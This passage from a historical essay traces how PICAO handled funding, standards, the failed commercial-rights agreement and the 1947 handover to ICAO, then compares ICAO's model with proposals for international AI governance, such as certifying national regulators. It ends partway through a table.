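The Assembly also set a general rule for requests of this kind. PICAO could use its budget for investigations, negotiations and conferences, but not to buy, build, maintain or operate facilities. If states later agreed to finance a project, they would have to repay any substantial sum PICAO had spent preparing it. If PICAO turned the request down, it would pay for the study. In Resolution XIX, the Assembly likewise kept the cost of the weather ships out of the general budget.

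This was a sensible rule for an organization that spent less than $2 million a year. Members with no flights to Athens would hardly have wanted to pay for its runways, and PICAO was already having trouble collecting ordinary contributions. A poor country could still get a proper study of its needs without paying first, but a well-justified project could go unfunded.

PICAO looked for other sources of money. The World Bank was willing to lend, on certain conditions, for construction and equipment but not for running costs. The Assembly also suggested a common fund to which all members would contribute. A committee of the Council concluded that this was not yet practicable and instead proposed a small emergency fund to keep essential services from breaking down.

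Iceland was more successful than Greece, partly because it could threaten to close something that airlines already used. In October 1946 it objected to interference from a long-range navigation station at Vik, on its south coast, and asked for international money to replace the station. The Council persuaded Iceland to keep the station open, asked the interested states whether they would contribute, and sent two officials to work out the details. Canada, France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, whose airlines used the station, concluded a temporary arrangement in April 1947.

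Help with Iceland's other services took much longer. The Dublin meeting recommended these services in March 1946, but ten governments agreed on how to finance them only in June 1948, more than a year after PICAO had ended.

A few governments could see that their own airlines would suffer if services in Iceland or the mid-Atlantic stopped. Iceland had little reason to maintain services mainly for foreign airlines, and no country owned the mid-Atlantic. An airport at Athens would also have served foreign airlines, but Greece would have kept a valuable national asset, and someone would have had to pay for construction before any airline benefited. In December 1946 Greece also asked for help restoring its weather stations. The Council did not grant this request because it was not fully convinced that other states should share the cost.

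## Which duties did states neglect, and which disputes stayed open?

PICAO's members had promised to file their airlines' contracts, send traffic statistics and apply the technical recommendations. By the Interim Assembly of May 1946, they had filed the contracts but sent almost no statistics, and nobody had checked how far they were applying the recommendations. The Assembly put off an agreement on commercial rights, and ICAO never achieved one. The Assembly also voted, by a majority of two, to fill the Council seat that the Chicago Conference had kept for the Soviet Union.

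### Contracts, statistics and standards

The New Zealand Delegation wrote that member states had "played their full part" in sending PICAO copies of their contracts and agreements. The Assembly praised the Council's preparations for recording and publishing these documents. It also asked the Council to minimize the list of documents that states had to file, so some governments probably found the list too long.

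States did much worse at reporting statistics. On 30 November 1945 PICAO sent out forms and asked for figures from January 1946 onwards. Six months later the Assembly called the response "negligible" and the missing figures "indispensable". The delegation blamed the war, because many airlines had restarted their services too recently to have reliable data. The forms were also partly to blame. The Assembly told the Council to clarify what counted as an "international air service", because governments could not otherwise know which flights to include. It also told PICAO to accept incomplete forms, and asked for comments by 1 August so that better forms would be ready before 1947.

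A government could file a contract by mailing a copy of a document it already had. For the statistics, it had to get its airlines to record their traffic in a new format and keep doing so. Governments were probably also more interested in each other's contracts than in each other's passenger counts.

The evidence on the technical recommendations is weaker. The delegation reported that states were applying them "as far as is presently practicable", but it named only New Zealand and did not say which recommendations it meant. That standard is also less demanding than the Interim Agreement's "as rapidly as possible". President Truman's message to the Senate that June, about countries developing their own safety rules, is evidence against the delegation's claim.

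Nobody inspected compliance or required states to report where their practices differed from PICAO's recommendations, so there is no count of how many states followed any given recommendation. PICAO could easily tell when a state had not sent its statistics or, as in a few cases, its financial contribution, but it had no such easy way to tell when a state was still using its old licensing rules. States may therefore seem to have been better at following technical recommendations than at filing statistics partly because technical failures were harder to see.

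### The draft agreement on commercial rights

The hardest commercial question the Chicago conference left open was the "fifth freedom", an airline's right to carry traffic between two foreign countries along its route. An American airline flying from New York to Cairo through London and Paris would need this right to sell a seat from London to Paris.

Long-distance airlines wanted the fifth freedom, the right to pick up passengers on the way, because few passengers travelled the whole route. Thomas's *International Economic Regulation of Air Transport I* quotes an American delegate's estimate that only 15 per cent of the traffic between New York and Buenos Aires was through traffic. Without the fifth freedom, the delegate argued, an aircraft from New York might reach Cairo with two or three seats occupied. Countries with mainly regional airlines feared that a large foreign airline already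 flying through could take the short-distance passengers on whom their own airlines depended.

PICAO's Air Transport Committee worked on a draft agreement for nine months. According to *Right of Innocent Passage* (Macbrayne, 1956), the draft granted all five freedoms on certain conditions, including rules on fares and on how much capacity an airline could offer. It let states make long-distance airlines charge more than regional ones where the two competed. An International Civil Air Transport Board would administer the agreement, with the power to hold hearings, examine witnesses under oath and recommend that the Assembly suspend a state that refused to comply.

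This was far more power than PICAO had over technical standards. The United States would support an advisory body but not one with mandatory powers, and it insisted on extensive fifth-freedom rights. New Zealand objected that the draft did too little to protect national airlines, and according to its delegation most countries agreed. Some members refused to call the draft "the basis" for an agreement, so the Committee agreed to send it to governments as "a basis".

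### The Bermuda Agreement

While PICAO was still drafting, Britain and the United States concluded their own deal at a conference in Bermuda on 11 February 1946. It named the routes that each country's airlines could fly and the points where they could pick up fifth-freedom traffic. The two governments would control fares, which the airlines would normally agree through their trade association. Each airline could at first decide how many flights to offer, within general principles, and the governments would review the results later.

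In the agreement, the United States accepted some economic control for the first time, and Britain stopped insisting that an international body should control traffic and capacity, Cooper writes in *Air Transport and World Organization*. He had advised the American delegation at Chicago and attended the 1946 Assembly as an observer. The agreement also gave PICAO a small role, since the governments could ask it for an advisory opinion on a dispute over fares.

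Britain also had a reason to compromise that was unrelated to aviation, since it badly needed an American loan that Congress had to approve. George Baker, who led the American delegation at Bermuda, later said that settling the main economic disagreements between the two countries was essential to getting that approval. PICAO's committee had no similar incentive to offer a reluctant government.

The two sides also left some of their disagreement unresolved in the text, which gave their airlines a "fair and equal opportunity" to operate. Lord Swinton, who had led the British delegation at Chicago, took this to mean that each country would provide half the flights. Baker said in 1947 that it did not mean this, and that the United States would never have signed an agreement that divided capacity. Two governments could accept this ambiguity because they could consult each other when it caused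 trouble. It would have been much riskier in a treaty among more than forty states.

Members of the New Zealand Delegation thought that PICAO's draft had been nearly acceptable to their government, and that the news from Bermuda "somewhat upset" the apparent agreement on it. They were probably right, but the draft already had serious opponents on both sides. The Bermuda agreement gave governments an alternative they could use at once. Within weeks, Britain and the United States had each signed a similar agreement with France, and Macbrayne counts seven more such American agreements that year. In most agreements of this type, the parties promised to bring them into line with any general treaty that took effect.

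### More study, and the idea of a world airline

At the Interim Assembly, the American delegation proposed delaying action on the draft. Its chairman, William Burden, conceded that too few countries had accepted the Transport Agreement, the American-sponsored treaty from Chicago, for it to serve as the basis of a worldwide scheme. He wanted a frank discussion, followed by further study and a new draft for the next Assembly. The Assembly accepted this proposal with some changes. It also affirmed unanimously that a general agreement was "the only solution compatible with the character" of ICAO. This committed governments to very little, since they agreed in the next resolution not to complete such an agreement at that meeting.

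David Wilson, New Zealand's chief delegate, supported the delay and said that PICAO should "make haste slowly". New Zealand still preferred a single international body to own and run the main long-distance airlines, as it and Australia had proposed at Chicago. Britain now supported the idea, and its chairman, Sir Donald Banks, called it the most effective way to develop international routes in an orderly manner. According to the New Zealand Delegation, Britain was the first major state to support it officially. Belgium made a similar statement.

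The delegation was too optimistic in calling this "marked progress". Banks had added that Britain would favour an ordinary agreement until enough other countries supported international ownership, and Britain had signed the Bermuda Agreement only three months earlier. But Britain raised the idea again at ICAO's first Assembly in May 1947. According to the newspaper report *Joint Ownership Suggested*, it proposed starting with jointly owned regional airlines if a worldwide company was not yet possible.

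PICAO carried out the further study through a sub-committee that met 23 times between October 1946 and January 1947, and the Air Transport Committee adopted a new draft on 26 February. The draft dropped the proposed Board and left disputes to tribunals. It allowed any airline authorized by its own government to fly to any member state without a separate agreement on routes. But such an airline could carry fifth-freedom traffic only where the airlines of the countries concerned did not provide enough seats.

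For example, if a British and a French airline already offered enough seats between London and Paris, an American airline could not add capacity for passengers travelling only between those cities. Thomas notes that this would have hurt every country with long-distance airlines, including Britain, France and the Netherlands.

A minority on the Committee wanted countries to keep negotiating routes in pairs, under common principles. The American delegate explained that a country could most easily protect its airlines by limiting how many countries it exchanged rights with. At Chicago the United States had argued for wide freedom to compete.

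ICAO's first Assembly could not agree on the new draft. Governments tried again in Geneva in November 1947 and failed, mainly over whether a country that granted a route also had to grant fifth-freedom rights on it. ICAO then asked its members for comments and data, but found in 1950 that too few had replied and that most replies were inadequate. In 1953 its Assembly concluded there was "no present prospect" of a universal agreement.

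### The seat kept for the Soviet Union

The Chicago Conference had filled only twenty of the twenty-one Council seats, in the hope that the Soviet Union would take the last. By May 1946 the Soviet Union had neither joined PICAO nor sent an observer. The United States, Canada and the South American republics wanted to give the seat to another state, while Britain, Australia, New Zealand and most of the European countries wanted to leave it open.

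The New Zealand Delegation records the main arguments. One side thought the Soviet Union had had plenty of time to show an interest, while the other wanted it to be able to take the seat if it later decided to join. Neither side knew what the Soviet Union intended, because PICAO had never approached it directly about the seat.

According to ICAO, the Interim Agreement provided that the Assembly should fill any Council vacancy at its next meeting, which was a reason to fill the seat. But the Council could work well with twenty members, as it had since August.

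A sub-commission recommended by a very narrow margin that the seat stay open. The full commission on general policy rejected this by 15 votes to 14, and the Assembly then decided by 20 to 18 to fill the seat.

In the secret ballot that followed, Ireland received 32 votes, Argentina 6 and South Africa 1. ICAO attributes Ireland's success especially to its contribution to the North Atlantic meeting in Dublin that March. American support must also have helped. *Extracts from the report of the Irish Delegation to the first assembly* (1946), published in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, records that the Americans said from the outset that they were determined to get Ireland elected. China, Sweden, France and Peru were also well disposed, so Ireland had goodwill from both sides of the earlier argument.

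The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, when it deposited its adherence to the Chicago Convention on 15 October. An empty seat on PICAO's Council probably would not have brought it in much sooner. Its news agency said it had stayed away from Chicago because of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and all three belonged to PICAO by May 1946. The Soviet Union also did not join when ICAO excluded Spain in 1947. The seat would have lasted only until ICAO elected its own Council in 1947. Still, a direct invitation would have taken PICAO little effort and might have shown what the Soviet government wanted.

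### Did PICAO succeed by keeping to technical matters?

PICAO achieved much more on technical subjects than on commercial ones, although its mandate included commercial questions and its Air Transport Committee spent much of its time on them. Other transport bodies had similar experiences. Cooper cites a United Nations commission that reported in May 1946 that agreements between governments on transport mostly concerned administration, safety and efficiency. The commission considered rates, routes and subsidies much harder.

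The distinction between technical and commercial matters explains only part of PICAO's record. Governments filed airline contracts, which were at least as commercial as traffic statistics. The choice of radio aids was technical, but manufacturers' sales depended on it, and the argument lasted until 1960. Yet nine governments agreed within eight days on who would pay for the North Atlantic weather ships.

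Governments seem to have had more to lose by agreeing on commercial rights than on weather ships. Every country whose airlines crossed the Atlantic gained from a weather ship, whoever ran it. But a foreign airline with the right to pick up passengers in London often took them from a British airline. A country with a well-placed airport could also trade access to it for something valuable, but a general treaty would have given that access to everyone at once.

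The form of the agreement also mattered. A government could accept a technical recommendation and apply it slowly, or only in part, without anyone in Montreal finding out, whereas both of PICAO's drafts on commercial rights included ways to enforce them against a government that did not comply. PICAO never tried to get governments to accept technical rules that were binding and enforceable in the same way, so its record cannot show that such rules would have been much easier to agree on than commercial rights.

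Another argument is that PICAO protected its technical work by keeping it separate from the commercial dispute. Some evidence supports this. The Assembly that postponed the commercial agreement also expressed satisfaction with the technical divisions, and the United States hosted radio demonstrations that October. But governments could also get their airlines flying by exchanging routes bilaterally, under the Bermuda Agreement and others modeled on it. Without those agreements, they would have had more reason to hold up the technical work until they got the commercial terms they wanted.

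## How did it hand over to ICAO, and how much of its work survived?

PICAO's staff, officers and committees carried on into ICAO almost unchanged, but its technical texts still needed a lot of work. When ICAO took over on 4 April 1947, it inherited recommendations on about ten technical subjects but no annexes. A New Zealand review in 1948 found that ICAO had adopted five annexes and that nine other sets of rules were still drafts.

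### Who would be in time for the first Council?

When the Interim Assembly opened on 21 May 1946, only eight states had ratified the Chicago Convention: Canada, China, the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Peru, Poland and Turkey. Only four of them sat on the Interim Council, so 16 of its 20 member governments had not yet committed themselves to PICAO's successor. Argentina joined during the Assembly, on 4 June according to the treaty list in the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* and on 7 June according to ICAO.

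Article 80 of the Chicago Convention required each party that still belonged to the Paris Convention to give notice of leaving it as soon as the new treaty took effect. A Paris member that changed over early could have ended up with no air navigation treaty in common with neighbours that had not, so it was safer for the Paris members to move together. But if they waited too long, 26 other states might bring the new treaty into force and elect ICAO's first Council without them, and Council members would serve for three years.

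The United States opposed any delay. Under the compromise in Resolution XVIII, which the New Zealand Delegation reprints, governments were to ratify as soon as they could but wait until 1 March 1947 to deposit their ratification documents. They were also to tell the Interim Council whether they expected to meet that date, and to notify it once they had completed the necessary legislation. The Council would pass on news of their progress, so a government could check that others were getting ready before it gave up its old treaty.

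The treaty list gives these totals:

| Date | States that had deposited | States bound by the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1946 | 8 | 0 |
| 31 December 1946 | 14 | 0 |
| 28 February 1947 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 March 1947 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 March 1947 | 26 | 0 |
| 4 April 1947 | 38 | 26 |
| 6 May 1947 (ICAO's Assembly opens) | 41 | 38 |

The joint deposit was less orderly than the resolution suggests. Mexico, Brazil, the United States, Ireland and Sweden deposited in 1946 without waiting for the joint date. New Zealand, one of the countries the date was meant to protect, missed it by six days.

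The date of ICAO's first Assembly probably helped the latecomers as much as the joint deposit did. Under Resolution XVIII, the Interim Council had to choose a date that would allow the widest representation of states on the new Council. The Assembly opened 32 days after the Convention took effect, and in that time the Convention became binding on twelve more states, including France, the Netherlands and New Zealand. By then it bound 16 of the 21 states on the Interim Council. Belgium and Norway made their deposits only the day before the Assembly opened, so the Convention did not bind them until 4 June.

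It is hard to tell how much delay the compromise caused. The Convention was still eight ratifications short at the end of February 1947, but some of the missing states may have finished their procedures months earlier and held back their documents, as the Assembly had asked. PICAO lost few members in the changeover. Of the 44 member states at the Interim Assembly, all but four (Honduras, Lebanon, Luxembourg and Syria) had joined the Convention by the end of March 1948.

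### Keeping the old organs at work

PICAO would end on the day ICAO came into existence, but ICAO would not yet have an Assembly or a Council. The Chicago Convention solved only part of this problem, by requiring the Interim Council to call ICAO's first Assembly. (ICAO's *The first Sessions of the Assembly* attributes this rule to Article 46 of the Interim Agreement, but that agreement has only 17 articles, and the rule is in Article 46 of the Convention.) Somebody also had to run the secretariat and answer governments in the meantime.

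Resolution XVIII filled the gap with several instructions:

- The Interim Council, its officers, the secretariat and PICAO's other organs would keep working under their existing rules until ICAO replaced them or gave other orders.
- The Interim Council would choose the time and place of ICAO's first Assembly and draft its agenda. Its President would open the meeting and preside until the delegates elected someone.
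- The Interim Council would draft rules of procedure for ICAO's Assembly, Council, commissions and committees. It would also recommend how ICAO should organize its work, based on PICAO's experience.
- ICAO's first Assembly could approve the accounts for PICAO's last financial year.

A provisional body could hardly bind its successor, and the resolution left ICAO free to change any of these arrangements, but ICAO did not have to decide anything on its first day. The assembly adopted the resolution without much argument, except over the deposit date.

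### Montreal

The Interim Assembly also chose ICAO's permanent seat, although some members doubted its right to do so. Article 45 of the Convention gave the decision to the Interim Assembly's final meeting, and in June 1946 nobody could be sure that this meeting was the last. The delegates agreed to hold an open discussion and then a secret ballot, in which they could vote for any country, including one not mentioned in the discussion.

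On 6 June Montreal won with 27 votes, ahead of Paris with nine, Geneva with four and an unnamed city in China with one. According to ICAO, Chile proposed Montreal, and Peru, the United States, Britain and Australia supported it. Delegates praised Canada's hospitality and its links with both Europe and the Americas. They also wanted the organization to be close to the United Nations, and in a country that had achieved a lot in aviation but was not one of the largest powers.

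PICAO never held a second Assembly, so the doubt about the delegates' authority had no practical effect. Choosing Montreal over Paris also made the handover easier. ICAO could keep PICAO's offices and did not have to move a secretariat of about 200 people in its first months. Staff who had already moved to Montreal with their families could stay.

### April to December 1947

On 3 April 1947, the day before the changeover, every member of PICAO's staff received a standard letter about their appointment in the secretariat during the transition. ICAO records that the mail room kept using PICAO's rubber stamp for incoming letters, with the "P" cut out. A letter postmarked 12 May was still addressed to Roper as Secretary General of PICAO.

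ICAO's first Assembly met in Montreal from 6 to 27 May. According to *International Civil Aviation Organization* (1947), a summary in the journal International Organization, the Assembly spent most of its time organizing the permanent agency. The delegates elected Arthur Drakeford of Australia as their president and set up six commissions, one more than PICAO's Assembly had. The additional commission dealt with financial and technical aid to member states, which the general policy commission had handled in 1946.

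ICAO's Council held its first meeting on 28 May, 54 days after the Convention took effect. It began by electing Warner President and appointing Roper Secretary General, so the two men who had led PICAO since August 1945 kept the same jobs. The session ended on 1 July.

Some of PICAO's commitments took longer to transfer. The Interim Agreement passed PICAO's records and property to ICAO, but PICAO had also promised to coordinate the North Atlantic weather ships. According to a later summary in the same journal, also called *International Civil Aviation Organization*, ICAO's Council formally accepted this responsibility only at its second session, which ended on 12 December 1947. By then ICAO had existed for eight months, and the first ships were already at sea.

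At the same session the Council authorized Roper to take on certain responsibilities for ICAN's premises and the distribution of its assets. ICAN closed at the end of that month. Roper knew ICAN well, so this part of the handover was probably easier for him than for anyone else.

### The United Nations and Spain

PICAO also negotiated ICAO's relationship with the United Nations. The Interim Assembly had authorized talks on condition that any agreement preserved PICAO's autonomy in the work for which governments had created it. ICAO gives the dates that followed:

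| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 June 1946 | The UN's Economic and Social Council tells its negotiators to open talks with PICAO |
| 27 to 28 September 1946 | The two sides agree on a draft at Lake Success, New York |
| 29 October 1946 | The Interim Council recommends the draft |
| 14 December 1946 | The UN General Assembly approves it |
| 13 May 1947 | ICAO's Assembly approves it by a unanimous vote of the 32 states present, and it takes effect |
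| 3 October 1947 | Warner signs the protocol |

The agreement made ICAO a specialized agency, which is an independent organization with formal links to the UN. Each body could send non-voting representatives to the other's relevant meetings.

For Spain the link had a serious consequence. In 1946 the UN General Assembly's *Relations of Members of the United Nations with Spain* recommended that Franco's government be "debarred from membership in international agencies" that the UN had set up or brought into relationship with itself. Spain belonged to PICAO, and its ratification had brought the Chicago Convention into force. (It made little difference to the timing, because New Zealand's deposit two days later would have had the same effect.)

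On 13 May, ICAO's Assembly approved both the UN agreement and an amendment to the Convention. The UK Foreign Office's *Protocol relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1961) gives the amendment's text. Under the new Article 93 bis, a state would automatically cease to be a member of ICAO if the UN General Assembly had recommended debarring its government from agencies like ICAO. A state expelled from the UN would normally lose its ICAO membership too. To return, it would need the approval of both the General Assembly and a majority of ICAO's Council.

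The amendment did not get the 28 ratifications it needed until 20 March 1961, and neither the United States nor France was among those 28 states. The article was therefore never legally in force during Spain's exclusion, and the list of parties that the UN published with the Convention in 1948 still includes Spain. In practice, however, Spain was outside ICAO. In August 1948, the United Nations discussed a report on how ICAO was carrying out the resolutions on Spain (United Nations, 1948).

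On 4 November 1950 the General Assembly voted by 38 to 10, with 12 abstentions, to let Spain join specialized agencies again, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *U.N. Eases Some Of Restrictions On Franco Spain* (1950). To arrange its entry into ICAO, Spain sent a delegation to the Council session that had opened in September.

This episode was unrelated to Spain's aviation, and PICAO had accepted Spain as a member. The agreement with the UN left ICAO's technical work independent, as PICAO had asked, but ICAO followed the UN's political judgement on who could take part in that work.

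### From recommendations to annexes

Experts revised PICAO's recommendations, and ICAO's Council then had to adopt each set and give member states a chance to disapprove. ICAO writes that the recommendations "would assume the title" of International Standards and Recommended Practices once the Convention took effect, which makes the change sound like only a renaming.

The Council adopted the first five annexes at its third session, in 1948 (*International Civil Aviation Organization*, 1948). The New Zealand review, archived on Papers Past, gives the dates from which they applied. The Council adopted Annex 7 at the session that opened on 18 January 1949 (*International Civil Aviation Organization*, 1949).

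| Annex | Subject | Chicago draft on the subject | Adopted | Applied from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel licensing | E | 1948, third session | 1 May 1949 |
| 2 | Rules of the air | C | 1948, third session | 1 January 1949 |
| 3 | Meteorological codes | I (part) | 1948, third session | 1 January 1949 |
| 4 | Aeronautical charts | J | 1948, third session | 1 March 1949 |
| 5 | Units for messages between air and ground | None | April 1948, third session | 1 January 1949 |
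| 7 | Nationality and registration marks | H | Early 1949, sixth session | |
| 8 | Airworthiness | G | 1949 | |
| 9 | Customs, immigration and health | K | 25 March 1949 | |

By 1953 ICAO had fifteen annexes. They included annexes on aircraft operations (Annex 6), telecommunications (10), air traffic services (11), search and rescue (12), accident inquiry (13), aerodromes (14) and aeronautical information services (15). ICAO numbered the annexes because letters in English alphabetical order could have caused confusion in other languages.

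Ten of the twelve Chicago drafts had a clear successor among these annexes. Draft L, on rescue and accident investigation, became two annexes. The other two drafts, on "airways systems" (draft A) and log books, did not get their own annexes. Four of the fifteen annexes, those on units, operations, aerodromes and information services, had no direct forerunner among the drafts. The choice of subjects therefore survived very well, though this is little evidence of how much of the wording did.

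The texts on the rules of the air and air traffic control were closely related but later diverged considerably. ICAN had covered both subjects in one annex, but the Chicago delegates wrote draft C for pilots and draft D for controllers. PICAO gave both drafts to a single Division, and by the Interim Assembly in the spring of 1946 it had sent governments recommendations on both subjects. The rules of the air became Annex 2 in 1948 and applied from 1 January 1949, four years after the Chicago draft.

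The air traffic control standards were still a draft when the New Zealand review appeared. By 1953 they had become Annex 11, on "air traffic services". They probably took longer than the rules of the air because they also affect how a government organizes a service with its own staff, buildings and radio links, and governments had set up these services in different ways. The rules of the air mostly cover what pilots do, such as which way to turn, so a government can apply them by changing its regulations and training.

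Aerodromes had no Chicago text of their own, and the nearest was draft A, on airways systems. PICAO created a Division for "aerodromes, air routes and ground aids", which also had recommendations ready by the spring of 1946. The subject was still on New Zealand's list of drafts in 1948 and had become Annex 14 by 1953. ICAO seems to have numbered its annexes roughly in order of adoption, so aerodromes would have been one of the last PICAO subjects to get one. Runway standards can be very expensive to meet, so governments had good reason to examine them closely.

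Cost may also explain why the Council could adopt the first five annexes together. Licences, flight rules, weather codes, charts and units mainly require new documents and training, while radio aids, aerodromes and airworthiness can require new equipment or new aircraft. Registration marks do not fit this explanation, since they are inexpensive to paint on an aircraft but were not adopted until 1949.

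### "Still far from settled"

The New Zealand review was an attempt to work out what the country had to do. It counts thirteen sets of technical standards and one on economic matters, which together contained "many thousands of provisions". National officials and ICAO's conferences had been working on them in detail since Chicago. The Council had adopted five of the thirteen technical sets, but the review, on Papers Past, describes the standards as "still far from settled".

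For the sets still in draft, the reviewers referred to a resolution of the Chicago Conference, which urged states to move their national practices towards the agreed ones as far and as rapidly as practicable. They did not mention the firmer promise that PICAO's members had made in the Interim Agreement, presumably because it had ended with PICAO. If so, a government's obligations on a subject such as air traffic control were weaker from April 1947 until ICAO adopted an annex on it.

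Even the adopted annexes caused difficulties. Articles 39 and 40 of the Convention required an aircraft's certificate or a pilot's licence to note any way in which it fell short of the international standard. The reviewers reported that this rule was open to objections, which they did not specify, and that ICAO was considering other ways to give states the information. One practical problem may have been that each change in a standard could have meant adding notes to thousands of licences.

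In about 24 meetings of experts in Montreal, PICAO had therefore done a substantial part of the work, but probably not most of it. ICAO still needed about a year to adopt the first annexes and several more to adopt the rest.

### The Air Navigation Commission

PICAO's Air Navigation Committee, whose members often lacked technical expertise, first met on 2 October 1945. It worked for 18 months under PICAO and another 22 under ICAO. Its successor was the Air Navigation Commission, whose members ICAO's Council was to appoint from candidates nominated by member states. They would act as experts rather than as representatives of their governments.

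ICAO's *The Air Navigation Commission* attributes the delay to the United States, which argued that the Committee was working well and that a change would disrupt the organization. Control was also an issue, since Council members directly controlled the Committee and the Commission would be more independent.

The two sides settled the matter at a small dinner party during ICAO's second Assembly, in Geneva in June 1948. Russell Adams, who led the American delegation, wanted to avoid a public confrontation, so he invited Max Hymans and Henri Bouché of France, Frederick Tymms of Britain and a few others. They agreed that the United States would stop opposing the Commission, and in return the Assembly would affirm that the Council kept supervision and control over all of the Commission's work. This compromise became Resolution A2-8.

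The Council passed the final resolution on 1 February 1949, and the Commission first met six days later. Walter Binaghi of Argentina chaired it, and the other eight members came from Brazil, Canada, China, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Sheffy wrote that the Commission never had more than nine members, perhaps before it first filled all twelve seats, which ICAO dates to November 1956.

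PICAO's Air Transport Committee also continued under ICAO. Its replacement first met on 19 January 1949, and ICAO notes that only the chairman changed. The change to an Air Navigation Commission was more than a formality, because its members had to be technically qualified. But by the time it met, the Council had already adopted the first five annexes on the advice of the Commission's predecessor.

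## What do AI proposals take from ICAO?

AI proposals mostly borrow from ICAO as it works today, and much of what they borrow is newer than PICAO. Under these proposals, specialists would draft common safety standards, governments would report where their own rules differ, international auditors would check national regulators, and countries would restrict trade with those whose regulators fail the check. Of these features, PICAO had only the specialists drafting standards. ICAO's members had to report differences from 1947, and ICAO started compulsory audits in 1999.

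### The main proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches four possible international bodies. One of them, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards for the most capable AI systems, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did. The paper gives ICAO as one of its examples for each of these tasks. It also suggests that states could refuse AI from countries the organization had not certified, much as they keep out flights from places "without ICAO-certification". This comparison is loose, because ICAO audits countries and publishes the results but does not certify them, and other governments decide how to respond to poor results.

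*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops the certification idea in much more detail. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole countries for how well they regulate civilian AI. Besides ICAO, the proposal draws on the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Both groups of co-authors included staff of companies that such standards would probably cover, Microsoft in one case and Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the other.

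Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) covers several international bodies and includes a chapter on ICAO by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz. Microsoft itself was most interested in ICAO's technical panels, the groups of specialists that draft standards. It suggested that government AI safety institutes could work with researchers and companies in the same way to define safeguards. It also compared registering an aircraft with notifying a government about a highly capable new model. Its general advice was to focus more on which functions AI governance needs than on which institution to copy.

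Later proposals tend to follow that advice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists ICAO among the usual precedents and finds that several proposals combine features from more than one of them. Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, does this in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), which argues for a World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in July 2025. Huang borrows inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency. From ICAO, Huang borrows expert committees and the practice of having states report where their national rules differ from the international standards.

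The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes common technical standards, incident investigation and compliance audits from ICAO and the International Maritime Organization. It proposes a system with the UN at its centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two people who led this work, also co-authored the certification proposal, so the overlap between the two proposals is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks.

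Some 2026 papers use aviation more narrowly. *Beyond Training*, on governing AI systems while people are using them, finds the comparison most useful for incident reporting. It cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate reports of AI incidents from legal liability and have independent bodies investigate them, as aviation does. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also points to compulsory reporting in aviation, citing a 2014 European law.

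### Certification, step by step

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries will first set up regulators of their own. The scheme would then work as follows:

1. **Standards.** The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum rules. In the example they give, each country would have to license the development and release of any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations (a million billion billion). It would also license the firms that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms.
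2. **National law.** Each country puts these rules into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the firms.
3. **Audit.** The IAIO checks whether the country has adopted the rules and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country. A country that cannot afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would still punish violations itself.
4. **Trade limits.** Participating countries refuse AI products if an uncertified country had any part in the supply chain. They can also withhold advanced chips and models from uncertified countries.

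Suppose a firm in an uncertified country trains a model, and a software company in a certified country builds it into a medical product. Other participants would refuse the product because of where the model came from. This would give the software company a reason to choose another model and the uncertified country's government a reason to fix its regulation.

Trager and colleagues add an optional rule that a country must adopt the trade limits itself to be certified. Governments usually prefer to let someone else bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, they would enforce the limits by default and need a political effort to stop. The proposal acknowledges that if one large market left, others could follow. The precedent for this rule comes from shipping.

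### Audits in aviation

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in January 1999, almost 52 years after ICAO replaced PICAO. According to Heffernan and Schwartz, the auditors examine a country's aviation laws and regulations, and their published reports identify any significant safety concerns. The auditors leave airlines and airports to national authorities. A country that does badly in an audit can also get help. Trager and colleagues describe how, after ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO's staff to train people there.

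ICAO cannot punish a country that fails to meet its standards, but other governments can. The FAA has done its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992 and puts each country in Category 1 (it meets ICAO's standards) or Category 2 (it does not). In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored its Category 1 rating in September 2023.

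The IAIO would therefore combine ICAO's audits with something like the FAA's pass-or-fail rating. The Mexican case is decent evidence that such a rating can get a government to improve its regulator, at least when the market at stake matters as much as the American one does to Mexico. It is weaker evidence for the AI proposal's trade limits, which are much harsher. Mexican airlines could not expand their service to the United States for 28 months, whereas an uncertified country could lose its whole export market for AI products.

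The AI proposal also reverses the order of events in aviation, where the United States began rating foreign regulators more than six years before ICAO's compulsory audits. In the proposal, the international body certifies countries first, and governments then write import rules around its certificates. The proposal does allow a large importer that doesn't want to wait to follow the FAA's example.

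*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades countries' capacity for AI oversight. Its criteria for cross-border work include recognition of foreign certificates and market-access rules for AI services. A poor grade might embarrass a government, but a poor FAA rating also blocked new routes.

Some AI proposals would give international bodies more power than ICAO has ever had. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a new treaty that would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause the development of a model if the risks were unacceptable. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so individual governments had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

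### Which features did PICAO have?

| Feature | When it began in aviation | Did PICAO have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists draft the technical texts | 1945 under PICAO; ICAN had expert sub-commissions earlier | Yes |
| Help for states | 1946, with studies and regional offices | In part |
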